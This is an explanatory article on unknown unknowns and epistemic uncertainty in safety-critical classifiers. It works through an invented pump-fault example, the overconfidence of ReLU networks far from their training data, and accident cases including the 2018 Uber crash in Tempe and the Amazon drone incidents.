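# Unknown unknowns and epistemic uncertainty in classifiers used in safety-critical engineering systems

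## What a classifier learns and what its training data leave out

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A car may use one to tell pedestrians from lampposts in camera images, and a water company may use one to tell sound pumps from failing ones. Engineers usually build classifiers by supervised learning, in which they collect examples, label each one correctly, and let an algorithm adjust the program until its output matches the labels well. An unknown unknown is an input of a kind missing from both the collected examples and the designers' list of situations. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the label that comes from not knowing the true relation between inputs and labels. Engineers study the two together because a classifier can give an unfamiliar input a wrong label with high confidence, and that label may then control a brake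 or a valve.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" was in use in American defence procurement by 1968, when Lieutenant General William B. Bunker sorted the technical problems of new weapons into known and unknown unknowns. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a press briefing in February 2002.

### Learning from examples

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard account of supervised learning. The training data are N pairs, each joining an input x, such as a set of sensor readings, to its label y. A candidate classifier h turns any input into a label h(x). A loss function ℓ puts a price on each answer, in the simplest case 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The algorithm searches a family of candidates for the one with the lowest average loss on the examples:

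average training loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Low loss on old examples is only a means. The designers want low loss on inputs still to come, that is, a low expected loss, or risk:

R(h) = ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) dP(x, y)

Here P is the training distribution, the process that produced the examples. P is not known directly, and the average over the examples can stand in for the risk only if the examples are independent draws from P and future inputs also come from P.

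Because the risk is an average, a classifier can have low risk and still perform badly on a small share of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case. The integral also weights inputs by P, so a region with zero probability under P adds nothing to it. If two classifiers agree wherever P has weight and give opposite labels everywhere else, their risks are identical, and no test on inputs drawn from P, however large, can show which does better elsewhere.

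The closed-world assumption is that training, testing and service inputs all come from one distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes ways this assumption fails. Some of the causes are ordinary, such as a camera starting to blur, one software module working in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit, or an owner importing a car built for American roads into Britain. Training data also have gaps from the first day, because some situations are too rare, expensive or dangerous to record.

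Conventional safety engineering avoids much of this trouble by specifying what the software must do. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, and engineers can check the program against it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and nobody can guarantee that it represents the possible inputs. Engineers cannot simply write the missing specification either. A rule that a pedestrian has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, excludes a person in a wheelchair, while "under eight feet tall" also describes many things that are not pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it,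 they found that about half of verification and half of testing cannot be done without a specification.

### An invented pump

The following example is invented, numbers included. A waterworks fits its pumps with two sensors, one for vibration in millimetres per second and one for bearing temperature in degrees Celsius. Over two years technicians label several thousand readings "healthy" or "worn bearing". Healthy pumps cluster around 2 mm/s and 50 °C, pumps with worn bearings around 6 mm/s and 75 °C. Training produces a simple classifier that computes a score

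s = 1.5 · (vibration − 4) + 0.1 · (temperature − 62)

and converts it into a probability of "worn bearing", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A typical healthy pump scores −4.2, which gives a probability of 1.5%. A typical worn bearing scores 4.3, which gives 98.7%. The classifier outputs the likelier label, and the probability it attaches to that label is its confidence.

The clusters overlap around 4 mm/s and 62 °C, where half of the recorded pumps turned out to have worn bearings. The score there is 0 and the probability is 50%. Such a reading is a known unknown. Its label is doubtful, but the training data include similar inputs, so engineers can use those data to estimate the uncertainty.

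One day an impeller, the spinning wheel that drives the water, cracks. The pump shakes at 12 mm/s while its bearing stays at a cool 45 °C. This reading is an unknown unknown, because nobody has recorded a pump in that state and the team's list of faults omits it. The score is 10.3, and the classifier outputs "worn bearing" with 99.997% confidence, higher than its confidence for a typical worn bearing. A crew replaces the sound bearing and restarts the pump with the impeller still cracked.

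The pattern extends beyond this example's particular numbers. Pires, Barandas and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation for Open Set Recognition* that most classifiers become more confident the farther an input is from the boundary between classes, so an unknown input far from the boundary gets a wrong label with very high confidence.

### Two kinds of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about a label that would remain even if we knew the true relation between inputs and labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it with a coin toss, for which even the best model can give only probabilities. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about this as about the coin toss, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

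For the pump, the true relation is the probability of each condition given the reading, p(y | x). Suppose an engineer knew for certain that half of all pumps at 4 mm/s and 62 °C have worn bearings. By the definition in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, she would have no epistemic uncertainty about that reading, though she still could not tell whether a particular pump had worn bearings. In practice, she can only estimate the proportion from recorded pumps. With 1,200 pumps, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. With twelve, it is about 14 points, and the true figure could easily be 35% or 65%. Her uncertainty about the true figure is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this approximation uncertainty when the algorithm has failed to find the best classifier in its family, and model uncertainty when the family may not contain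 a good enough one.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is described. *JUCAL* lists measuring additional features as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A microphone on the casing, for example, might separate healthy pumps from worn ones at 4 mm/s and 62 °C, reducing uncertainty that looked irreducible with two sensors. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about the coin. Someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation.

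Suppose that a reading of 12 mm/s with a cool bearing always means a cracked impeller. The reading then carries no aleatoric uncertainty, and the classifier's error comes entirely from epistemic uncertainty. This case is worse than that of the twelve pumps because neither of the classifier's two labels is correct. Textbooks often describe epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduce, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the data must sufficiently cover the input space. Two more years of records would not reduce the uncertainty here if none of them included a cracked impeller.

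### Unknown to whom?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces. If a self-driving car's training images all come from dry summer roads, a snowy street is OOD, even though the designers know that it snows. Because they know, they can put snow on their list, forbid the car to drive in it, or collect images of snowy roads. They can do none of this for a situation that has not occurred to them, so the definition of an unknown unknown mentions the designers' list as well as the data.

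By this standard, the cracked impeller qualifies only because the invented team forgot it. Many other pump engineers could have told them that impellers crack. If the team had listed the fault but had no recordings of it, it would belong in the same category as snow. The classifier's score would still be 10.3, but the team could have warned the crew.

Training data can also cover a fault without people knowing it, because the fault is recorded under the wrong name. For example, a workshop technician may have filed a few pumps with cracked impellers under "worn bearing".

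A researcher who tests a classifier on unfamiliar inputs has to choose them, so someone must already have thought of them. Such tests therefore use out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as stand-ins for unknown unknowns. A method can score well on these inputs even if they represent unknown unknowns poorly.

Hodge and colleagues divide possible inputs into nested regions, which helps to locate an input before asking who knew about it. The largest region contains everything the system could encounter. Within it is the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers have designed and approved the system. Within that domain is the part that the trained model adequately represents, and this part also has gaps.

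| Where the input falls | Traffic-sign example of Hodge and colleagues | Pump counterpart (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for the European market | A pump approved for clean water carries slurry |
| Inside the domain, missing from the data | A rare sign that occurs in only a few training images | A cracked impeller in ordinary service |
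| Covered by the data, badly learned | A sign the model failed to learn because developers tuned training for the best overall score | A smaller pump type, well recorded, that the single score formula fits poorly |

Safety claims hold only inside the operational design domain. Outside it, the system should in principle not rely on them, although Hodge and colleagues warn that in a complex environment it is hard to recognise when the system has left the domain. The middle row is more troubling for a safety engineer, because the pump with the cracked impeller is running in approved conditions, and whoever signed the safety argument claimed to have covered them. For fully autonomous vehicles with no limit on where they drive, the domain is the whole world, so the top row disappears and its contents move into the other two.

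Badly learned inputs are a different problem from unfamiliar ones, even if the confident errors look the same from outside. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that a well-known image classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Hodge and colleagues count badly learned inputs as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. The narrower sense used here excludes them, because the remedy is better training on data the engineers already have. The middle row also covers more extreme cases than Hodge and colleagues' example, a rare sign that did appear in a few images. The map doesn't separate unforeseen gaps from known ones, so a fault that nobody thought of and a winter recording campaign that somebody postponed both belong in the middle row.

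### Rival vocabularies

Researchers mostly agree that a case like the cracked impeller counts as an "unknown unknown", but they disagree about what else does and about how the term relates to epistemic uncertainty.

Kshetry and Varshney (2019), in *Safety in the Face of Unknown Unknowns*, whose applications include wastewater treatment plants, treat the two terms as equivalent, using "epistemic uncertainty (unknown unknowns)" for confident errors on samples from an unfamiliar distribution. The doubt about the cracked impeller is epistemic, but so is the doubt that comes from having only twelve recorded pumps near the overlap, and nobody would call those readings an unknown unknown.

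Salay and Czarnecki sort new cases by their similarity to labelled ones. A new case is a known unknown if it is close enough to labelled cases that its label follows automatically, as when a pedestrian moves slightly within the picture. All other new cases are unknown unknowns. Engineers can apply this rule to a data set, but it has an odd and probably unintended result. A new reading from the overlap has neighbours with both labels, so it gets no automatic label and counts as an unknown unknown.

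In open-set recognition, the branch of machine learning that allows for categories absent from training, the terms apply to classes. Pires and colleagues use an existing scheme in which known classes have their own labelled examples, known unknown classes appear in training only as examples of "something else", and unknown unknown classes, such as a cracked impeller, do not appear at all. The scheme does not cover snow on a stop sign, because the class is familiar and only its appearance has changed. Hodge and colleagues would call the snow a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same.

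Some safety engineers add a third term. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020), both at Bosch, use "epistemic" for gaps the developers know about, or known unknowns, and "ontological uncertainty" for complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system. They imagine a universe that everyone believes has two planets. Uneven mass inside the planets makes predictions somewhat inaccurate, which is epistemic uncertainty, while an undiscovered third planet makes the model wrong, which is ontological. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Redundant components and uncertainty-aware software hardly help with ontological uncertainty, but observation in the field can reveal what the developers missed. They admit that the boundary is blurred and suggest using the observer's surprise as a rough guide.

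Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, come closest to the usage here. They call overlap between classes a "known-unknown" and a mismatch between training and test inputs an "unknown-unknown". They keep both apart from epistemic uncertainty, which they define as uncertainty about the model's parameters. Their sequel, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), drops this separation and treats "epistemic" and "distributional" as two names for the same thing. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still uses the phrase "distributional (epistemic) uncertainty".

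*Machine Learning* (2025), a survey that compares the language of physicists and machine-learning researchers, reports that the latter usually use "epistemic" to mean uncertainty about the trained model's parameters. This meaning leaves out errors like the one in the pump example. Even if enough data established the numbers 1.5 and 0.1 in the score formula beyond reasonable doubt, the classifier would still label the cracked impeller a worn bearing.

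Even when inputs are familiar, researchers disagree about what "epistemic uncertainty" means. Training might rule out every candidate model but two, one that classifies a given reading as "healthy" with complete confidence and another that classifies it as "worn bearing" with equal confidence. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) uses a case of this form to show that published definitions conflict. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to zero if defined by how few remain. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic is itself the problem, because researchers want to name more than two quantities and have used the same word for measures that need not rise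 and fall together.

Here, "epistemic uncertainty" therefore refers to a kind of doubt, whatever formula is proposed for it, and "unknown unknown" refers to a kind of input. Gansch and Adee's ontological uncertainty needs no separate name because the mention of the designers' list already covers it. Much of the dispute in the engineering literature is over whether a classifier's estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty rises when it receives an unknown unknown, and treating the two terms as synonyms would settle that question by definition instead of by testing.

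## Why unfamiliar inputs are dangerous in physical systems

In the invented waterworks, the mislabelled impeller led to the loss of a sound bearing and perhaps a pump. The same kind of mistake in a car or a drone can kill someone, which makes it a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) proposes a definition of safety for systems that learn from data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extends this work to cyber-physical systems, which join computation to moving parts, with surgical robots and self-driving cars as the main examples.

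### Risk is only half of safety

Both papers borrow a definition of safety from the risk theorist Niklas Möller and his colleagues, in which making a system safe means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a spam filter that hides an email is a nuisance, not a safety problem. Risk is the expected severity of outcomes when engineers know their probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty, in this usage, covers outcomes whose probabilities engineers do not fully know but could in principle be learned. Doubt about the label of a cracked impeller is one example.

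Varshney notes that some decision theorists think probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, which would make the second half of the definition redundant. On their view, the waterworks would estimate the probability of "a fault missing from our list", multiply it by the cost and add the product to the risk. But the waterworks has no data for that estimate. A guess of one in a million would make the problem negligible in the calculation without changing the pump. That seems a good enough reason to keep risk and epistemic uncertainty separate, as Varshney does. However, the definition names two quantities to reduce without giving a way to weigh them against each other, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether to spend a budget on halving a familiar kind of collision or on guarding against unlisted ones.

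Supervised learning deals with the risk. The usual loss compares only the two labels, but Varshney argues that the human cost of an error can depend on the input as well. The risk then becomes

R(h) = ∫∫ L(x, h(x), y) · f(x, y) dy dx

where f is the probability density of inputs and labels, and L is the cost of answering h(x) to the input x when the truth is y. A car that takes a pedestrian for a lamppost, for example, does far more harm if she is in its lane than if she is behind a fence.

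Varshney and Alemzadeh give three reasons why a low average loss on the training examples is not enough for safety.

The training examples may come from the wrong distribution. Engineers who know how service conditions differ from the training data can sometimes correct for this, for instance by giving more weight to the examples that resemble service inputs, but not if they have no way of knowing which distribution they sampled.

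Even if the training data come from the right distribution, they may include no examples from large regions of the input space where f is very small. The classifier's answer there depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the family of candidates. The pump classifier assumes that a straight line separates healthy pumps from worn ones, and this assumption alone determines the label at 12 mm/s. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that cyber-physical systems have so many possible outcomes that training examples cannot give even mild coverage of them.

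A system may also make too few decisions for its average error rate to predict its observed error rate reliably. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Its observed error rate over ten million clicks on a news site will almost certainly be within 0.01 percentage points of 1%. Over ten decisions in an operating theatre, it has a 9.6% chance of making at least one error, which would put the observed rate at 10% or more. Anyone who knows the 1% rate can calculate this risk, so it reflects chance more than ignorance. Ignorance becomes the problem if the 1% comes from a test set that lacks the dangerous cases.

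Varshney observes that high stakes and high uncertainty tend to go together. A web portal that picks the top news story can train on billions of clicks and experiment on its visitors, and its mistakes hurt nobody. Applications where mistakes have serious consequences usually have less data and less freedom to experiment. Large vehicle fleets are a partial exception because they record huge amounts of ordinary driving, but their operators can't run experiments that endanger pedestrians to fill gaps in the data.

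### Confidence far from the data

The simplest classifiers become more confident in regions without training examples, as happened with the cracked impeller. If confidence fell there instead, the system could stop or ask for help, and these regions would be less dangerous. The pump classifier is a logistic classifier, and its formula turns a score of 2 into a probability of 0.88, regardless of how many training examples lie nearby. An input ten times as far out in the same direction gets a score of 20 and a probability of 1 minus about two in a billion.

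The input does not have to be extreme. If someone replaced the pump's thermometer with one that reads in Fahrenheit, it would read 122 for a typical healthy pump at 2 mm/s and 50 °C. The pump's score would be 1.5 · (2 − 4) + 0.1 · (122 − 62) = 3, and the classifier would label it "worn bearing" with 95% confidence.

Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why engineers treat distance from the decision boundary as a sign of certainty. Where training examples are dense, the boundary runs through the overlap between classes, so inputs near it are more doubtful than those far away. In regions without training examples, the boundary is only an extension of the learned formula. They write that distance from it is "fairly meaningless" in those regions and that engineers should not use it to decide when the classifier abstains.

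Neural networks can learn much more complicated boundaries, but many of them have the same problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and, between layers, replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

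1. Each unit in the network outputs either zero or its weighted sum. As long as the pattern of zeros stays the same, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, in which class k has the score vₖ·x + aₖ.
2. A finite network has finitely many such patterns. They divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, each with its own formula.
3. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx travels outwards along a straight line. It cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
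4. Inside that last region, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ). For the winning class this gap grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's formula gives two classes identical weights, because a tie between them would then persist no matter how far out the input went. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The result holds for almost every x, except in directions where two classes tie exactly. It also covers convolutional and residual layers, which are standard in image classifiers.

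Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the scores by a constant T to make a network less confident. With T = 10, the gap between scores still grows without limit, only ten times more slowly. Another common fix, rejecting low-confidence inputs, fails because the network assigns these inputs high confidence.

The theorem concerns inputs scaled without bound, which limits what it implies for a real machine. It doesn't specify how far an input must be scaled before confidence becomes high, and confidence can dip as the input crosses from region to region. It doesn't apply to an input with an unfamiliar pattern but ordinary magnitude, such as an image of a stop sign covered in snow. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

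They therefore generated 10,000 images of random noise for each of four networks and looked for the smallest scaling factor α that produced 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, between 8 and 10 for two trained on small photographs of objects, and 28 for one trained on house numbers. After they clipped the scaled images to the permitted range of pixel values, each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. Limiting pixel values therefore does not by itself prevent overconfidence, although a working camera seldom produces pure noise.

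Their results on real pictures are less dramatic. A network trained on ten kinds of object had a mean confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on new pictures of the familiar objects. This drop was too small to be useful, since a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. In these networks, each training example adds a bump to the scores, and the bump shrinks towards zero with distance. Far from all examples, every score is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and described a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem. They also tried penalising confidence on noise when training their ReLU networks. This raised the median α to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the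 network trained on digits, but left it at 9.9 for the network trained on a hundred kinds of object.

### What a physical system adds

Confident errors are worse in several ways when a classifier is connected to a machine than when it only sorts documents.

One danger is the lack of time for human review. In a hospital, a doctor can recheck a scan when the classifier's result is uncertain. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that when a system must respond within milliseconds, the only remaining options resemble a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of it. Even these options require a safe way to stop, which an aircraft in flight may not have.

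Some actions by physical systems cannot be undone. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to their propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had caused the software to treat the drones as landed. Cutting the power is correct on the ground, but at those heights a correct reading a second later is too late to help. The cause of the faulty readings is in dispute. Claims Journal mentions a software update that made the sensors more sensitive to rain, whereas Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that official investigators found no rain in the area that day. The probable cause reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES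 LLC MK30* mentions the update but not the weather. If the update caused the faulty readings, Amazon had changed the input its landing logic relied on. A wrong landing decision had the same consequence whether a trained model or a fixed rule made it.

The machine's actions also change its next input. A car's camera images depend on how the car has just steered and braked, but the usual theory treats inputs as independent draws. Thirty images of the same pedestrian in one second do not give the classifier thirty independent chances to recognise her. In robotic surgery, Varshney and Alemzadeh note, tissue moves and deforms while the robot sutures it. The training data often come from skilled surgeons performing elementary gestures. A bad stitch may therefore leave the robot with a wound that none of those surgeons would have produced, and so with an input even less like the training data.

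Finally, a whole fleet can share a fault. Vehicles with identical software are likely to fail in the same situations, whereas human drivers have different weaknesses. The drones at Pendleton fell four minutes apart. Shared software also allows one correction to repair every vehicle, but the operator must first learn of the fault and stop the fleet.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The following table condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving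 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
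| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software detected the pedestrian in good time but never labelled her as one. The wrong labels led it to mispredict her movement, because it gave each object a goal based on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, to travel along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed, so each time it relabelled her it lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

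The automated Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 at times classified her as "other", its category for unknown objects. This was arguably the best label the software gave her, but it assigned no goal to objects in that category and treated them as stationary. A classifier can correctly label an object as unknown and still contribute to an accident if the rest of the system treats unknown objects as harmless.

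By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had predicted a collision that the car could avoid only by braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre. After the pause, the car still could not avoid the collision within the braking limit, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the severity of a crash. So the car only began to slow gradually and sounded an alert before it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as one of the contributing factors.

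The crash is weaker evidence for confident errors than its fame suggests. The NTSB's timeline lists the software's labels but not its confidence in them, and the labels changed several times in four seconds, which looks more like uncertainty than confident error. The NTSB also gives two explanations for why the software never assigned the right label. In its factual section, it attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk at that spot, because the software wasn't designed to account for jaywalking. In its analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians, and that classifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

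Uber had foreseen this kind of situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing away from junctions, and Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that developers testing in cities should anticipate such crossings. Hindsight may have influenced that conclusion, but it cannot explain the operator training, which predates the crash. Volvo had also equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variants of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

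Whether Uber knew about the hazard depends on how finely it is described. Uber knew that pedestrians cross away from junctions, but it may well never have considered that its system could repeatedly relabel a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and delete the record of her movement each time. Almost any accident is foreseeable in broad terms, even if nobody foresaw its details. The broad description matters more for engineering here because it was enough to suggest a remedy. After the crash, Uber allowed for jaywalking, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and permitted hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

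### Two later investigations

In 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, was controlling steering and speed, while the driver remained responsible for watching the road. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away in either crash, according to CNN (2026). The car struck in San Antonio was stopped in the centre lane of an interstate highway, which is an ordinary hazard. Making the driver responsible for spotting hazards already assumed that the system would miss some. A classifier may have met an unfamiliar input, but the system could also have failed to brake because the sensors missed the car, the software detected and ignored it, or the design did not provide for braking in that situation. The NTSB called for performance standards for such systems, better driver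 monitoring, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding.

In the other case, an Amazon delivery drone flew into the boom of a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. An unofficial copy of the NTSB's record, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), gives the order of events. The crane reached the site at 5:30 a.m. Amazon's ground crew scanned the surroundings from a rooftop at about 6:58, as it did twice a day, and found no obstruction. The crane's crew raised it to about 197 feet between 7:30 and 8:00. The drone took off at 9:47 on a route planned at about 200 feet and hit the boom two minutes later. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) records that a second drone of the same model struck the same crane at about 9:58, while the crane operator was still dealing with the first.

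Amazon knew about obstructions, since the scans existed to find them. The procedure did not allow for one that appeared between scans, although construction crews routinely raise cranes in half an hour. By the standard applied to Tempe, the operating procedure left out a foreseeable hazard. Consistent with this, Amazon said nothing was wrong with the drones or their technology, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, and added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

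DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) objects that Amazon designed this model to detect and avoid obstacles on its own, so either that function failed or the flight planning had a gap. The NTSB's record does not show which, because it gives no probable cause and does not describe what the onboard detection did. It also does not mention whether a trained classifier was involved. If one was, and it labelled the boom as open sky, the crane could have been an out-of-distribution input for the classifier even if it was on Amazon's list of hazards.

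## First view: the classifier can measure its own ignorance

The pump classifier labelled the cracked impeller with 99.997% confidence because training had left it with a single formula, which it applied to every reading. Researchers who hold the first view think keeping only one formula is the mistake. Many formulas fit the technicians' records about equally well, so they must give similar answers where there are records, but their answers can differ where there are none. A system can therefore measure its epistemic uncertainty about each input by keeping many formulas and calculating how far their answers differ. It can do this even if nobody has recorded a cracked impeller or thought of one.

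A standard neural network outputs a probability for each class but, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, gives no information about how far to trust those probabilities. They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. But a system can often refuse or delay a decision, and then the source matters because more examples can reduce only the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

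### Averaging over models

Bayesian inference gives the idea a precise form. Each candidate model M starts with a prior probability P(M). The training data D then change its weight:

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) · P(D | M)

The last factor is the probability that M gives to the labels the technicians actually recorded, so models that fit badly lose nearly all their weight. The prediction for a new input x is the weighted average over all the models:

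P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, M) dP(M | D)

The average of the models' predictions does not show how much the classifier knows. Senge, Bösner and colleagues, in *Reliable Classification*, compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything. Averaging gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, and only the spread of the models around that average distinguishes knowledge from ignorance.

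A Gaussian process shows how that spread can grow with distance from the data. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, and its central ingredient is a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs depend on each other. When the task is to predict a number from noisy measurements, Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the variance of the prediction at x as

variance = k(x, x) + σ² − k(x, X) · [K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ · k(X, x)

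Here X stands for the training inputs, K(X, X) for the matrix of kernel values between them, I for the identity matrix and σ² for the noise variance, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The remaining, epistemic part starts at k(x, x), the uncertainty before any data, and the last term subtracts the reduction due to the training data.

With a single training example, a noise variance of 0.1 and a kernel of e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, the epistemic variance is 0.09 at the example, 0.67 at distance 1, 0.98 at distance 2 and almost 1 at distance 3. Far from the example, the kernel is close to zero, so the example barely reduces the variance from its prior value of 1. Classification needs an extra step to turn function values into probabilities, so the exact formula no longer applies, but the behaviour is similar. Far from the data, the average probability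 in a two-class problem returns to 50% if the function's prior mean is zero.

However, the unit of distance is an assumption. Suppose the waterworks measures distance by vibration alone. If one unit is 1 mm/s, the cracked impeller at 12 mm/s is six units beyond the typical worn bearing, and the process is as uncertain as it can be. If one unit is 10 mm/s, the same reading is only 0.6 units away and looks fairly familiar. Engineers can tune the unit on their training data, but those data include no pump at 12 mm/s, so they can't show which unit is right for that reading.

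### Splitting the doubt in two

Entropy is the usual measure of how doubtful a set of class probabilities is. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. For two classes it runs from 0, when one class is certain, to 0.693, when both are equally likely. Given several models, the total splits exactly:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

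Researchers interpret the average entropy, which measures the uncertainty within each model's prediction, as aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, which measures how much the predictions differ between models, as epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain mutual information as the information about the model's parameters that one would gain by learning the true label. If all the models predict the same probabilities, the label doesn't help to choose between them.

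| Probability of "worn bearing" from two models | Total (nats) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first row is the overlap between healthy and worn pumps, a known unknown. The second is what a cracked impeller should produce if the first view is right. The total uncertainty is the same as in the first row, but nearly all of it is epistemic. The third row is an easy, familiar case, but an undetected unknown unknown looks the same, because two models that make the same confident mistake produce the same numbers as two models that are right.

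The pump classifier has this problem. A second invented classifier, with the score 1.3 · (vibration − 4) + 0.12 · (temperature − 62), treats typical healthy and worn pumps almost exactly as the first one does. For the cracked impeller, the two give "worn bearing" probabilities of 99.997% and 99.98%, and the mutual information is about 0.00004 nats. For an ordinary reading of 5 mm/s and 62 °C, they give 82% and 79%, and the mutual information is about 0.0008 nats. The measured epistemic uncertainty is therefore about twenty times higher for the familiar reading than for the fault nobody had seen.

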